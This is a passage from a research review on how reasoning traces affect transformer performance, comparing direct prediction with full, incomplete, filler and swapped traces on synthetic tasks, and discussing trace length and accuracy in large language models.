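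They reproduced the problem with a path-finding task in which five branches leave a central node. The training traces took the correct next step 70% of the time and jumped back to the start 30% of the time. The transformer could not learn which branch was correct, so it split the 70% among all five, about 14% each. Jumping back to the start, at 30%, was therefore the most probable step, so greedy decoding kept choosing it. When the training traces also included some wrong branches, accuracy was near zero with greedy decoding but 72% when the model sampled its steps.

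PITA's traces also contain many backtracking steps, and its models also use greedy decoding. But the traces never return to a failed branch, so a model that had learned them well would not loop. Testing PHP with sampling would show how many of the unfinished traces are due to greedy decoding. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports loops in most of the large reasoning models it covers and links one type, in which numbers repeat, to tasks that require long written expansions.

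### Correct verdicts from faulty proofs

Tong and colleagues also used Lean to check 100 traces per family, all written by 7-billion-parameter models.

| Family | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with a correct trace |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | 86 | 72 |
| IMPLY | 59 | 23 |
| OR | 95 | 86 |
| PHP | 48 | 30 |

Traces improved accuracy most on IMPLY, but more than half of the correct verdicts there came after a trace with at least one error. Only one of the 37 IMPLY traces that ended in "true" contained a valid proof, although about 14% of the test statements are provable. Carrying out valid proofs therefore can't be the main reason for the gain on IMPLY.

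The faulty traces still resembled real proofs. On average, Lean accepted the first 74% of the steps in an IMPLY trace and the first 82% in a PHP trace before it found an error.

### Whether the problem or the trace is deep

Task depth measures the length of one particular search, and a direct answer may need far fewer steps. An OR statement is true exactly when the variable on the left also appears in the list on the right. A transformer can check this with a single lookup, however long the list is, so it's not surprising that direct prediction gets every OR statement right. The trace instead takes the list apart one bracket at a time and copies what remains after every step, so it uses thousands of tokens to answer the same question.

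PHP may also be easier for direct prediction than its depth suggests. Its 51,000 statements come from only 36 sets of conditions on the pigeons and holes, each written with about 1,400 arrangements of brackets on average. The arrangement can change the length of the trace but never the answer, so the same conditions can appear in training with a short trace and in the test with a long one. A direct model could do well by learning to recognize the 36 sets, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence that it can solve longer problems. Excluding some sets from training entirely would rule this out.

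The traces are also especially long for false statements. About 87% of the PHP test statements are false, and for each one the trace has to go through every branch of the search. A single placement of the pigeons that breaks the statement would refute it, as in the example with pigeon 1 in hole 1. The model would still have to find such a placement, but it could write it down in a few tokens. If the traces refuted false statements this way, PHP would be much shallower by Tong and colleagues' measure, even with the same statements.

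Tong and colleagues accept that their comparison can't separate the effects of depth and breadth from those of syntax, vocabulary, text length and how the proof search works. On Horn clauses, Vompa and Tammet's networks did better with traces that listed only the derived statements in order, even on hierarchical problems deeper than those in training, so depth alone didn't make traces harmful there. PITA also fixes one trace for each statement, so it can't show whether a trace of the best length, as in Wu and colleagues' addition task, would have beaten direct prediction.

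The search program in PITA builds on earlier work in which training on dead ends helped. In *Learn from Failure*, An, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to prove propositional statements and tested it on proofs longer than those in training. It succeeded on 59.3% when the training data contained only correct paths and on 88.7% when the data also included failed attempts. Longer searches helped less, with success falling to 72.4% when An and colleagues chose training traces without favoring shorter searches.

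In their experiment, Lean computed the new proof state after each step, so the model only had to choose steps. A PITA model must write every state itself, including all the assumptions carried over from earlier ones. Letting Lean supply the states in PITA would help separate mistakes in deduction from mistakes in writing long text. If PHP accuracy then rose to the level of direct prediction, copying and bookkeeping would account for most of the lost accuracy.

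A model trained with reinforcement learning doesn't have to imitate a fixed search. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* uses this kind of training on synthetic logic puzzles and finds that the compute needed grows as a power of proof depth. The exponent ranges from 1.05 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the richest, so doubling the proof depth multiplies the training compute by about 2 to 6. These figures measure the compute needed to learn proofs of a certain depth, not how well a model handles proofs deeper than those in training.

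### What training on proofs contributes

A PITA trace contains hundreds or thousands of training tokens, while a direct answer contains only a verdict. As in the Boolean tree task, these extra tokens might explain the cases where traces do better.

To check this, Tong and colleagues continued training two copies of models already trained on traces. One copy learned to give the verdict immediately, over 500 further updates, while the other continued with traces for about the same number of additional target tokens. The table shows median accuracy on longer proofs. The models had 0.5 billion parameters for PHP and 7 billion for all other families.

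| Family | Switched to direct answers | Continued with traces |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | 69% | 82% |
| IMPLY | 30% | 57% |
| OR | 100% | 96.5% |
| PHP | 48% | 2% |

Writing the trace still helped on FULL and IMPLY when both copies had been trained on proofs, so earlier training on proofs was not enough to make direct answers as good. The PHP result is too uncertain to add much, because it comes from only four or five runs and the middle half of the direct results ranged from 16% to 80%.

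Because verdicts are so short, matching the number of tokens meant that the copy trained on direct answers saw far more statements during this stage than the other. On IMPLY, 99% of those statements were true, so the additional training would have strengthened its tendency to answer "true". A fairer test would use equal numbers of true and false statements or keep both targets throughout, as Vompa and Tammet did in joint training.

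### A simpler task with chains of symbols

Tong and colleagues then looked for the same reversal in a task simple enough to analyze mathematically. The task is a version of transitive inference, which concludes "x implies z" from "x implies y" and "y implies z". It has $B$ separate branches (the breadth) with $D$ symbols each (the depth).

Suppose one branch is A1 → A2 → A3 → A4 and another is C1 → C2 → C3 → C4. If the question is whether A1 implies A4, the direct network answers immediately. The network with traces first lists the other symbols in A4's branch, which gives "A1, A2, A3, yes". If the question is whether C1 implies A4, it writes the same list but answers "no", because C1 isn't in the list. Training uses pairs of symbols up to a fixed distance apart, and the test uses pairs further apart.

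The transformer has one layer, one attention head and no information about the order of its inputs. Its width $H$ is the number of values it uses to represent each symbol. The table shows how the largest depth and breadth the transformer can learn grow with $H$, and how accuracy on distant pairs changes with breadth.

| | Learnable depth | Learnable breadth | Accuracy on distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
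| Direct prediction | $D \propto H$ | $B \propto H^2$ | Falls as $1/B^2$ |
| Reasoning trace | $D \propto \sqrt{H}$ | $B \propto H^2$ | Stays constant |

Doubling the depth therefore requires a network twice as wide for direct prediction but four times as wide with traces.

Tong and colleagues explain these results with a margin argument. The margin is how far the network's outputs are from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and training tends to find parameters that make it large. The trained networks spread attention almost evenly over the input, so they in effect average the vectors of all the symbols.

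For direct prediction, the best margin comes from internal units that respond positively to every symbol in half of the branches and negatively to every symbol in the other half, so that two symbols from the same branch reinforce each other. Each unit has only $H$ weights to store its responses to $B$ branches of $D$ symbols each, and the responses interfere when there are too many symbols. For a fixed number of branches, this limits $D$ to about $H$. The number of branches can grow faster because each unit can respond to only a few branches, but a unit can't detect pairs from a branch if it responds to only a few of that branch's symbols.

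With a trace, the network has to detect whether the first symbol appears a second time in the list. In an average of $L$ random vectors, a repeated symbol raises the variance of each value from $1/L$ to $(L+2)/L^2$, a relative increase of $2/L$. An estimate of the variance from $H$ values has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/H}$. The repetition is therefore detectable only if roughly

$$\frac{2}{L} > \sqrt{\frac{2}{H}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L < \sqrt{2H}.$$

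The list grows with $D$, so the depth can grow only as $\sqrt{H}$.

This limit depends on the network averaging its whole input. A transformer with more layers could compare the first symbol with each symbol in the list and find the repetition directly. The calculation also treats the symbols' vectors as new for every question, although they stay fixed throughout training.

The direct network does worse with more branches because of the examples with the answer "no". In these, each symbol appears with symbols from all the other branches, which lowers the network's output. Nearby pairs from the same branch raise it again, but distant pairs never appear in training. The network therefore answers "no" more often to distant pairs that should get a "yes" as the number of branches grows. Listing the whole branch avoids this because the list contains the same symbols however far apart the pair is,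 and the network ignores their order.

Tong and colleagues warn that this task is much simpler than PITA and may involve different mechanisms. One difference is that the two symbols in a "no" example always come from different branches, so the network only has to detect whether both symbols are in the same branch and never has to distinguish "A1 implies A4" from "A4 implies A1".

The traces also have the same length in training and in the test, since they always list a whole branch. The theory further assumes that the trace is complete and correct. It predicts that a network with traces that is perfect on nearby pairs will also be perfect on distant ones, at any depth it can learn, but on PHP, models with traces did well within the training range and failed beyond it. The theory describes a difficulty in reading a long trace, whereas more than three quarters of the errors on PHP occurred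 because the models did not finish writing one.

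## Efficient, incomplete and meaningless traces

In PITA, each statement came with only one trace. Other researchers have kept the task fixed and changed the steps, making them less efficient, leaving some out, or replacing them with text unrelated to the problem.

### Backtracking and dynamic programming

*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the efficiency of traces for finding the path with the lowest total weight through a graph. Each graph has up to seven columns of points, with one start in the first column and one goal in the last. Links run from each column to the next and have a weight of at most 5.

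The trace lists partial routes with their total cost so far. Suppose the start S links to A (cost 3) and B (cost 1). A and B link to C (costs 1 and 2), and C links to the goal T (cost 1). Two possible traces are:

| Step | Column by column | Depth first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S A, 3 | S A, 3 |
| 2 | S B, 1 | S A C, 4 |
| 3 | S A C, 4 | S A C T, 5 |
| 4 | S B C, 3 | S B, 1 |
| 5 | S B C T, 4 | S B C, 3 |
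| 6 | | S B C T, 4 |

The first trace uses dynamic programming, which finds the shortest route to every point in a column before moving on, so it never has to redo later steps. The depth-first trace follows one route to the goal, then backtracks, and repeats later steps whenever it finds a shorter way to an earlier point. The dynamic programming trace took 33 steps on average, and the depth-first trace took 58. A third kind, which chose the next link at random, took 43.

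Alberghi and colleagues trained three-layer transformers with 28.5 million parameters. Direct prediction failed on the larger graphs. When each kind of trace had 128 million training tokens, the depth-first network was the most accurate, followed by dynamic programming and then random order. The depth-first network came first even though its traces were longer and it therefore trained on about a third fewer graphs. With equal numbers of graphs, its lead was larger, but it also had more training text.

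Length alone doesn't explain the advantage of depth-first traces. Writing every dynamic-programming step twice in a row raised the average trace length to 65 steps, more than in the depth-first traces, but slightly lowered accuracy.

Alberghi and colleagues explain the result through next-token confidence, the average probability a network gives to the tokens it writes. Confidence was highest for depth-first traces and lowest for random order. A depth-first step usually extends the route just written, so the network can more easily predict what comes next. They suggest this makes the training signal easier to learn from.

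However, part of the difference in confidence comes from how the program wrote the traces. When it could extend several routes of the same length, it picked one at random. Dynamic programming often leaves a column of links to pick from, while a depth-first search usually leaves only the links from the point it just reached. Even a perfect network couldn't predict the random picks, so it would be less confident on the dynamic-programming traces. Processing each column in a fixed order would remove this disadvantage, and dynamic programming might then do as well or better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that predictable traces are easier to learn, but weaker evidence that inefficient traces are.

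A network's higher confidence could also be a result of learning the task better, rather than the cause.

Greedy decoding also hurt networks trained on the random traces. In one version, the program discarded finished dynamic-programming steps half the time and had to redo them later. With greedy decoding, networks trained on these traces found the best route only 18% of the time and wrote an average of 231 steps, compared with 65 in training. Sampling raised accuracy to 81% and cut the average to 74 steps. Pipis and colleagues found the same kind of loop in their path-finding task. For the traces in random order, sampling raised accuracy from 82% to 87%, so greedy decoding explains some of their poor accuracy.

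### Leaving steps out

A trace can also be short because it skips steps. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed steps at random from the training traces of three tasks.

One task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, the answer is 2, and one such subsequence is 3, 4. The trace goes through the list one number at a time. At the 4, it lists the lengths already recorded for the smaller numbers before it (1 for the 3 and 1 for the 1), then records 2 as the length for the 4 and updates the best length so far. The training lists had 4 or 16 numbers, and the test lists had 10.

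In the second task, the model counts the routes along a row of positions, some of them blocked, using moves of one, two or three positions. It was trained on rows of 20 and 40 positions and tested on rows of 30. In the third task, the model recovers equations from example values and applies them to new values. The test used different numbers of variables and equations from those in training. Wang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers from scratch for the first two tasks and fine-tuned a small language model, Phi-3.5-mini, for the third. The table gives the percentages of correct answers with complete traces and with no traces.

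| Task | Direct, familiar | Direct, new | Trace, familiar | Trace, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting routes | 83 | 21 | 100 | 81 |
| Increasing subsequence | 97 | 14 | 99.5 | 75 |
| Equations, first test | 39 | 2 | 100 | 95.9 |
| Equations, second test | 49 | 12.6 | 95 | 90.5 |

Wang and colleagues summarize the direct results as about 80% on familiar problems and 10% on new ones. The figures in their table average 67% and 12%, because direct prediction never mastered even the familiar equations. The gap between direct prediction and traces on new problems is large either way, and may be underestimated, since a trace counted as correct only if its intermediate values were also right.

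In the first two tasks, the test lengths lie between the training lengths, so the network doesn't have to extrapolate. Direct prediction still failed on these tasks, and more data did little to help. After ten million examples, it got only about 30% of the new problems right.

To make incomplete traces, Wang and colleagues kept 70%, 50% or 30% of the steps. Networks were most accurate on new problems when trained on all or 70% of the steps, and less accurate when trained on only 30 to 50%. With 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, networks trained on complete traces reached 55 to 75% accuracy on new problems, while those trained on fewer steps stayed below 40%.

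Gaps in a trace likely hurt performance because they remove values that later steps need. If the step for the 4 is missing, its length is missing too, and the network has to work it out again when a later number depends on it. Random gaps also make a trace less predictable, which might be enough to cause harm, but this explanation is less likely because dropping a fixed portion of the steps also hurt performance on new problems in preliminary tests.

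Valle and Reid got the opposite result in their bracket task, where randomly skipping 15% of the steps in the training traces improved accuracy. Accuracy at finding the path to the deepest leaf rose in all six ways they split the data. It rose from 85.2% to 95.4% when the held-out depths were scattered at random, and from 54.7% to 66.7% when the deepest trees were held out. On a second task with shorter traces, finding the largest group of sibling leaves, the effect was small and mixed in most cases.

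The two results are compatible because the traces have different contents. Each step of a bracket trace copies the entire remaining tree. If one step is missing, the next line still contains the full state, and the network only has to remove two branches at once. In the subsequence task, each step contributes a value that the next step might not repeat. The bracket task also had a much smaller share of missing steps.

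Another comparison by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. In the equation traces, they either repeated the relevant conditions at each step or left them out. Repeating the conditions raised accuracy on new problems from 12.6% to 94.7% in one test and from 55.8% to 95.2% in the other. Without the repetition, the model also did much worse on the training problems, so the shorter traces were harder to learn.

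### Dots in place of steps

Filler tokens carry no content and only add positions to the text. In Pfau and Merrill's main task (2024), the input is a list of multi-digit entries, and the question is whether any three of them sum to zero modulo 10 in every digit position. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the last three entries give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first position and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second.

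A written trace for this task lists the sum of every pair of entries. With a row of dots in place of the trace, a transformer can compute the same sums without writing them out. At each dot, one layer adds a pair and the next layer checks whether a third entry cancels the sum. The answer position then checks whether any dot had a match. The computation at each dot doesn't depend on the results at the others, so the model can do them all in parallel.

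On lists of 12 entries with three digits each, a four-layer transformer got 66% right when answering directly, which is close to guessing, and 100% with dots. Half of its training examples had dots and the other half had the written pair sums. In a similar test with 14 entries, networks trained on dots alone stayed at about 71%, no better than without them. Eight of nine training runs also failed to teach the use of dots when the written traces checked one triple at a time, and only if the previous check had succeeded. The networks thus needed written examples of a parallel method before they could carry it out with dots.

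Writing real intermediate steps can take a transformer beyond TC⁰, but writing a polynomial number of dots can't. Dots therefore can't replace a long chain of dependent steps such as the cup rearrangements, assuming that tracking the cups lies outside TC⁰.

Language models from 2023, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary benchmarks. Brauer and colleagues found gains in two newer models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With filler between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations and from 54% to 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. On adding two recalled facts, it rose only from 21% to 24%. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less, and filler before the question didn't help at all.

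They also report that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. (The 34% given earlier for this model is the figure with filler.)

These models do use the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate values from the network's internal state there. They also copied the stored state at the filler positions from one addition question into another with a different fact. The model then gave the first question's answer in 13% of cases, and in general that answer became much more probable.

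These values are arranged differently than in a written trace. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it. With filler dots, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. Filler seems to give the model more room for the computation it already does in one pass.

*Expanding Computation Spaces* found gains on multiple-choice questions too.

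The largest improvement among the many types and amounts of filler in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) was 12.4 percentage points, so a typical gain is probably smaller. Smaller models generally gained more than larger ones. More than 64 padding tokens severely lowered accuracy in every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

### Traces from the wrong problem

Unlike dots, which contain no information, some traces contain the wrong information. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 380 million parameters to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Their traces record the steps of A* search, a standard algorithm that repeatedly extends the path whose length so far plus estimated distance to the goal is lowest. In the swapped version of the training data, every maze kept its correct path but had the trace of a different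 maze.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on the same three kinds of data. The table shows the percentage of correct paths after training on mazes without loops.

| Network and test mazes | Answer only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, same type as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small network, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
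| Qwen3-8B, same type as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |

In the small networks, traces from the wrong maze helped about as much as correct ones. In a separate experiment with cave-like mazes that had loops, they helped more than correct ones, giving 89.1% accuracy compared with 56.2%. The gap remained when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training from different starting parameters. They conclude that the traces don't improve performance through the meaning a reader finds in them.

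Swapped traces can do better than correct ones partly because a network can safely ignore them. Across all the test mazes, about 36% of the traces from the small network trained on correct traces broke the format at some point, compared with 10% from the one trained on swapped traces. A format error affects the answer only if the answer depends on the trace. The operations-only model in the equation task also withstood random steps because it could ignore them.

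Accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces rose, so mixing the two kinds of trace did more harm than swapping all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that a network can learn either to use its trace or to ignore it, but does worse when the kind of trace is unpredictable.

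The Qwen3-8B results don't support the broader conclusion. Swapped traces did slightly worse than answers alone on most types of maze, while correct traces added 21 points on mazes with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the others and note that Qwen may have been exposed to maze problems before. Irrelevant traces did little damage on these mazes, but the results don't show that they helped.

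*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, repeated the swap on synthetic word problems. Each sentence of a trace calculates one quantity, as in "z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14", with all arithmetic modulo 23. The networks had 124 million parameters and trained on problems of up to 15 operations. Another version of the traces shuffled the words and numbers of the first few sentences and left the rest intact.

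| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Here, swapped traces were worse than no traces. The 81.7% comes mostly from short problems, and on the longest ones these networks did little better than the 15% they would get by always answering zero.

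Shuffling the first 10% of the trace did not reduce accuracy, although none of the resulting traces passed the check. The shuffled part covers the first quantities, which are often simple, and each later sentence repeats the values it uses. The network therefore has to work out a few early values internally, but it can still read and write all the others, so the result doesn't show that it could do without correct steps. With 30% shuffled, accuracy at 15 operations was lower but still three times that of direct prediction.

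### Which tasks need correct content

Extra positions alone help most when a problem consists of many small, independent operations, such as searching for three entries that cancel. They can also help with a short chain of dependent steps, such as DeepSeek V3's systems of equations, if the chain fits within the network's layers. Word problems with 15 operations need a longer chain of results, and the small networks solved them reliably only when the trace contained most of those results. The Bayes networks also needed the right values in the trace, since irrelevant variables didn't help.

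The bracket tasks belong in the same group, although the control there is less clean. Replacing the trace with dots lowered accuracy on the sibling task from 97.8% to 30.3%, far below the 91.7% of direct prediction. Adding positions shouldn't by itself make a network so much less accurate. Valle and Reid's networks had to generate the dots themselves, and the right number depended on the tree, so many errors may have come from generating the wrong number of them.

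The maze result is the hardest to interpret because a trace from another maze provides both extra positions and many more examples of how grid cells connect, which could help the network learn to find paths. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test dots, which would provide only the extra positions, or a swapped trace placed after the answer, which would provide only the examples.

### Correct answers from invalid traces

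A correct answer is weak evidence that a network used its steps if it could have answered without them. On word problems of up to four operations, even the networks with swapped traces got nearly every answer right. At 15 operations, networks without useful traces got at most a quarter of the answers right, while networks trained on correct traces got 98.8% right, so most of the latter's correct answers must have depended on the trace.

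A trace can still contain mistakes when the final answer is correct. For networks trained only on correct traces, 0.5% of correct answers followed an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. In about half of these cases at 23 operations, the format and arithmetic were fine, and the error could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. Usually, a step had used the wrong quantity.

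Some of these answers are probably correct by luck. About 15% of the answers are zero, and a wrong factor doesn't change the product when the other factor is zero. The check also rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if that quantity has the same value as the right one, so an invalid trace may still have contributed to the answer.

A trace without unnecessary steps does not necessarily show that the network planned it. Networks trained on traces with no unnecessary quantities almost never wrote any, and earlier researchers took this as a sign of planning. But when the training traces worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40% of the networks' own traces at 15 operations had no unnecessary ones. The networks trained on traces without unnecessary quantities also wrote more unnecessary steps when asked about a quantity in the middle of the chain. They tended to continue towards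 the quantity at the end, as every training question had required, though they did so in fewer than 10% of the problems they solved.

Training that rewards correct answers can further weaken the link between correct answers and valid traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained the small network for cave-like mazes further in this way, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

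*State over Tokens* distinguishes between tokens as a store of information for the network and tokens as English text for a reader. Changing the tokens and checking whether the answer changes tests the first role. In Xin's box task, a wrong arrangement in the trace nearly always led to a wrong answer, so the models were using what they had written. Brauer and colleagues' transplants gave the same kind of evidence for filler tokens, which mean nothing to a reader.

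## What carries over to large language models

A large language model in ordinary use differs from the networks in these experiments in four ways. It is trained on a vast mix of text, reinforcement learning has usually shaped its reasoning traces, nobody knows the full set of steps it can take, and it can backtrack after a mistake.

### Differences from the synthetic tasks

The training text of a large model is mostly undisclosed. It also contains many worked solutions, so the model may already have learned a procedure that a small network has to learn from the experiment's examples.

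Most of the small networks imitated traces written by a program, which set the size of each step. Reinforcement learning can change that size. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter language models on chains of arithmetic operations, using traces that combined two operations in every step. The models could then solve long problems with an even number of operations, but they stayed near chance on odd numbers, where one operation needs its own step. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on problems of 9 to 15 operations, rewarding only correct answers. The models learned to split the steps and began to solve problems with odd numbers of operations, from 25 to 103. A model trained this way may therefore avoid some of the harm caused by imitating badly chosen traces.

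The tree of possible steps is also unknown for an ordinary problem. Nadgir and colleagues point out that benchmarks don't record every reasoning path, which makes the degree hard to measure. They suggest inferring it from results. If longer reasoning helps, the degree was probably above its optimum, and if it hurts, probably below. But either result fits the theory, so this method can't test it.

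Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, reconstructed trees from finished traces. They cut each trace at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 match each piece to a step of the solution. A new branch starts wherever the trace returns to an earlier step. These trees contain only the branches the model wrote down, whereas the theory of small choices concerns all the options it had. A trace that goes straight to the answer gives a tree with a single branch, however many wrong steps were possible.

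Backtracking weakens the assumption that one wrong step ruins the answer. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, counted words that suggest a change of course in traces on competition mathematics. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 217 such words per trace. The list includes "but" and "however", so the number of actual changes is lower. Still, a model that can correct itself may need extra text after a mistake but reach the right answer anyway.

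### Entropy on written solutions

Nadgir and colleagues checked whether traces consist of small choices by running Qwen3-32B on 4,407 human-written solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K. At each position, they recorded the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and $\ln m$ when $m$ tokens share it equally, so it roughly indicates the number of options.

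The average entropy on the solutions was about a tenth of that on Wikipedia text. When the prompt asked for only the answer, the entropy of the first answer token was about as high as on Wikipedia.

They also estimated the intrinsic dimension, $d$, as the number of independent directions that account for 80% of the variation in the model's next-token scores. $d$ was similar for solutions and direct answers and stayed roughly constant throughout the text. In terms of their theory, writing out the solution reduces the number of options without changing $d$.

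This is weak evidence that small choices cause the benefit. The model didn't write these solutions. At every position it was given correct text up to that point, so the measurement leaves out what happens when the model continues from its own steps.

Much of a solution is also predictable for reasons unrelated to the deduction. After "Natalia sold 48/2=24 clips in", the next word is almost certainly the name of a month. Names, units and copied numbers lower the average prediction error, even if the few tokens that decide the approach are hard to predict. The GSM8K test set has only 1,319 problems, so most of the 4,407 solutions must come from the public training set. Qwen3 may have been trained on that set, which could lower the average further.

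The comparison is also between the direct answer and a single token of the trace, although the theory adds up the errors of all steps. If a solution has 100 tokens, each with a tenth of the entropy of one direct-answer token, its total entropy is ten times that of the direct-answer token. This total overstates the difficulty because it includes harmless choices of wording, but the average per token ignores the number of steps.

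Other explanations predict the same result. For example, if writing out a value shortens the next calculation, the model should be more certain of the next token however many options there were.

The measured dimension $d$ is also hard to use in the theory. The optimal degree is $e^{d/2}$, which would be about 22,000 for a $d$ of only 20. Almost no step in a word problem has that many plausible continuations, so the theory would predict that traces do harm on problems where they clearly help.

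Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, also propose that a trace narrows the range of possible outputs, in their case by leading the model through an answer template. Models performed better when their outputs followed the template more closely. This is a correlation, and models may follow the template more closely because they can solve the problem.

A model can have low entropy over its final answers without writing a trace. *Omanic* (2026) tests models on questions that combine several facts. After fine-tuning on similar questions, a model had lower entropy over its final answers when it answered directly than the original model had with a trace.

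### Accuracy and trace length

Nadgir and colleagues also looked for the best trace length on real problems. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five prompts on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. The prompt that asked for only the important steps produced the shortest answers. The other four asked for progressively more: every step, then checks, then explanations, and finally a repeat of each check. Error was lowest at intermediate lengths.

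The prompts changed more than the length, because each came with worked examples in the matching style. The short GSM8K example gives Natalia's May sales as 24 clips, then gives the total of 72 without showing the addition. The longest example checks each calculation twice. So the short end of the curve reflects missing steps, and the long end reflects repeated checks. The theory instead describes length that comes from taking a longer path through a tree.

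The evidence from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, is weaker still. Nadgir and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on problems from 2022 to 2024, sorted the problems by average trace length, and split them into four unequal groups. They chose the split that gave the clearest signal, which makes a best length more likely to appear by chance. The three years contain 90 problems, and the smallest group has only about 15. The group with the longest traces had no clear best length, although longer reasoning could still raise its error. Nadgir and colleagues accept that these experiments don't prove that language models have a best reasoning length.

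Sampling several answers from the same prompt varies their length without changing the instructions. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, drew ten answers per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models and ranked them by length. On GSM8K and MATH, accuracy usually rose slightly with length and then fell. Across the four combinations of model and benchmark, the shortest answers were the most accurate once, the second shortest twice, and the fourth shortest once.

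On MATH, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. But generation stopped at about 8,000 tokens, so some of the long answers were probably wrong only because they were cut off.

Hassid and colleagues removed unfinished answers from a similar comparison. They drew 20 answers per question from four larger models and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of 30 competition problems.

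| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest | Average tokens, shortest | Average tokens, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 7,083 | 19,098 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 5,791 | 19,233 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 10,109 | 21,867 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 12,750 | 24,615 |

The longest answers were clearly worse for every model. The shortest answers beat randomly chosen ones less consistently. QwQ-32B, for example, scored 66.7% on AIME 2025 with its shortest answers and 72.3% with random ones.

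These results show that length predicts errors, but not that it causes them. A model that finds a good approach early can stop early, while one that is stuck keeps trying. In that case, the extra text results from the difficulty. Length can still help in choosing an answer. When Hassid and colleagues ran several attempts in parallel, a majority vote among the first three to finish usually gave better results than a vote among all of them.

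Their fine-tuning experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. They generated ten traces for each of 1,000 problems and trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the shortest, the longest or a random trace for each problem. Average accuracy on the competition problems was 57.9% after training on the shortest traces, 56.0% after the longest and 56.3% after random ones. These differences are far smaller than those in the table. But the trained models' own traces differed in length by only about 8%, so the experiment provides little evidence about much shorter or longer reasoning.

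Models also used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of the questions as on the easiest third. Averaging over questions of different difficulty therefore mixes two patterns, since harder questions need longer traces but the shorter traces for any one question are more often correct.

The shape of a trace predicts errors better than its length does. Jiang and colleagues collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from five reasoning models and trained classifiers to tell them apart. Classifiers that used only length were 67 to 72% accurate across the models, and those that used the tree reconstructed from the trace were 71 to 77% accurate. The largest gains were on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, where length alone was often little better than guessing. Excessive branching often accompanied wrong answers. This too could be a symptom of difficulty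 rather than a cause of errors, since a model that hasn't found a working approach tries more alternatives.

### Reasoning with a short memory

In their October paper, Nadgir and colleagues tested whether large models need their whole trace. They let Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B attend only to the prompt and a limited number of the most recent tokens. The models had no special training for this. They tested the models on 192 problems each from GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

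The table shows how many recent tokens each model needed to reach 75% of its normal accuracy. In the control, Qwen3-14B could attend to the prompt and the same number of tokens picked at random from its trace.

| Benchmark | Recent tokens needed, 14B | Recent tokens needed, 32B | Average length of correct traces | Share of normal accuracy with random tokens, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70 | 40 | over 990 | 0% |
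| MATH-500 | 400 | 400 | over 4,000 | 2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 900 | 600 | over 6,000 | 27% |

With a memory about a tenth as long as the average trace, both models kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on GSM8K and 80% on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, the larger model kept 80% and the smaller one 65%.

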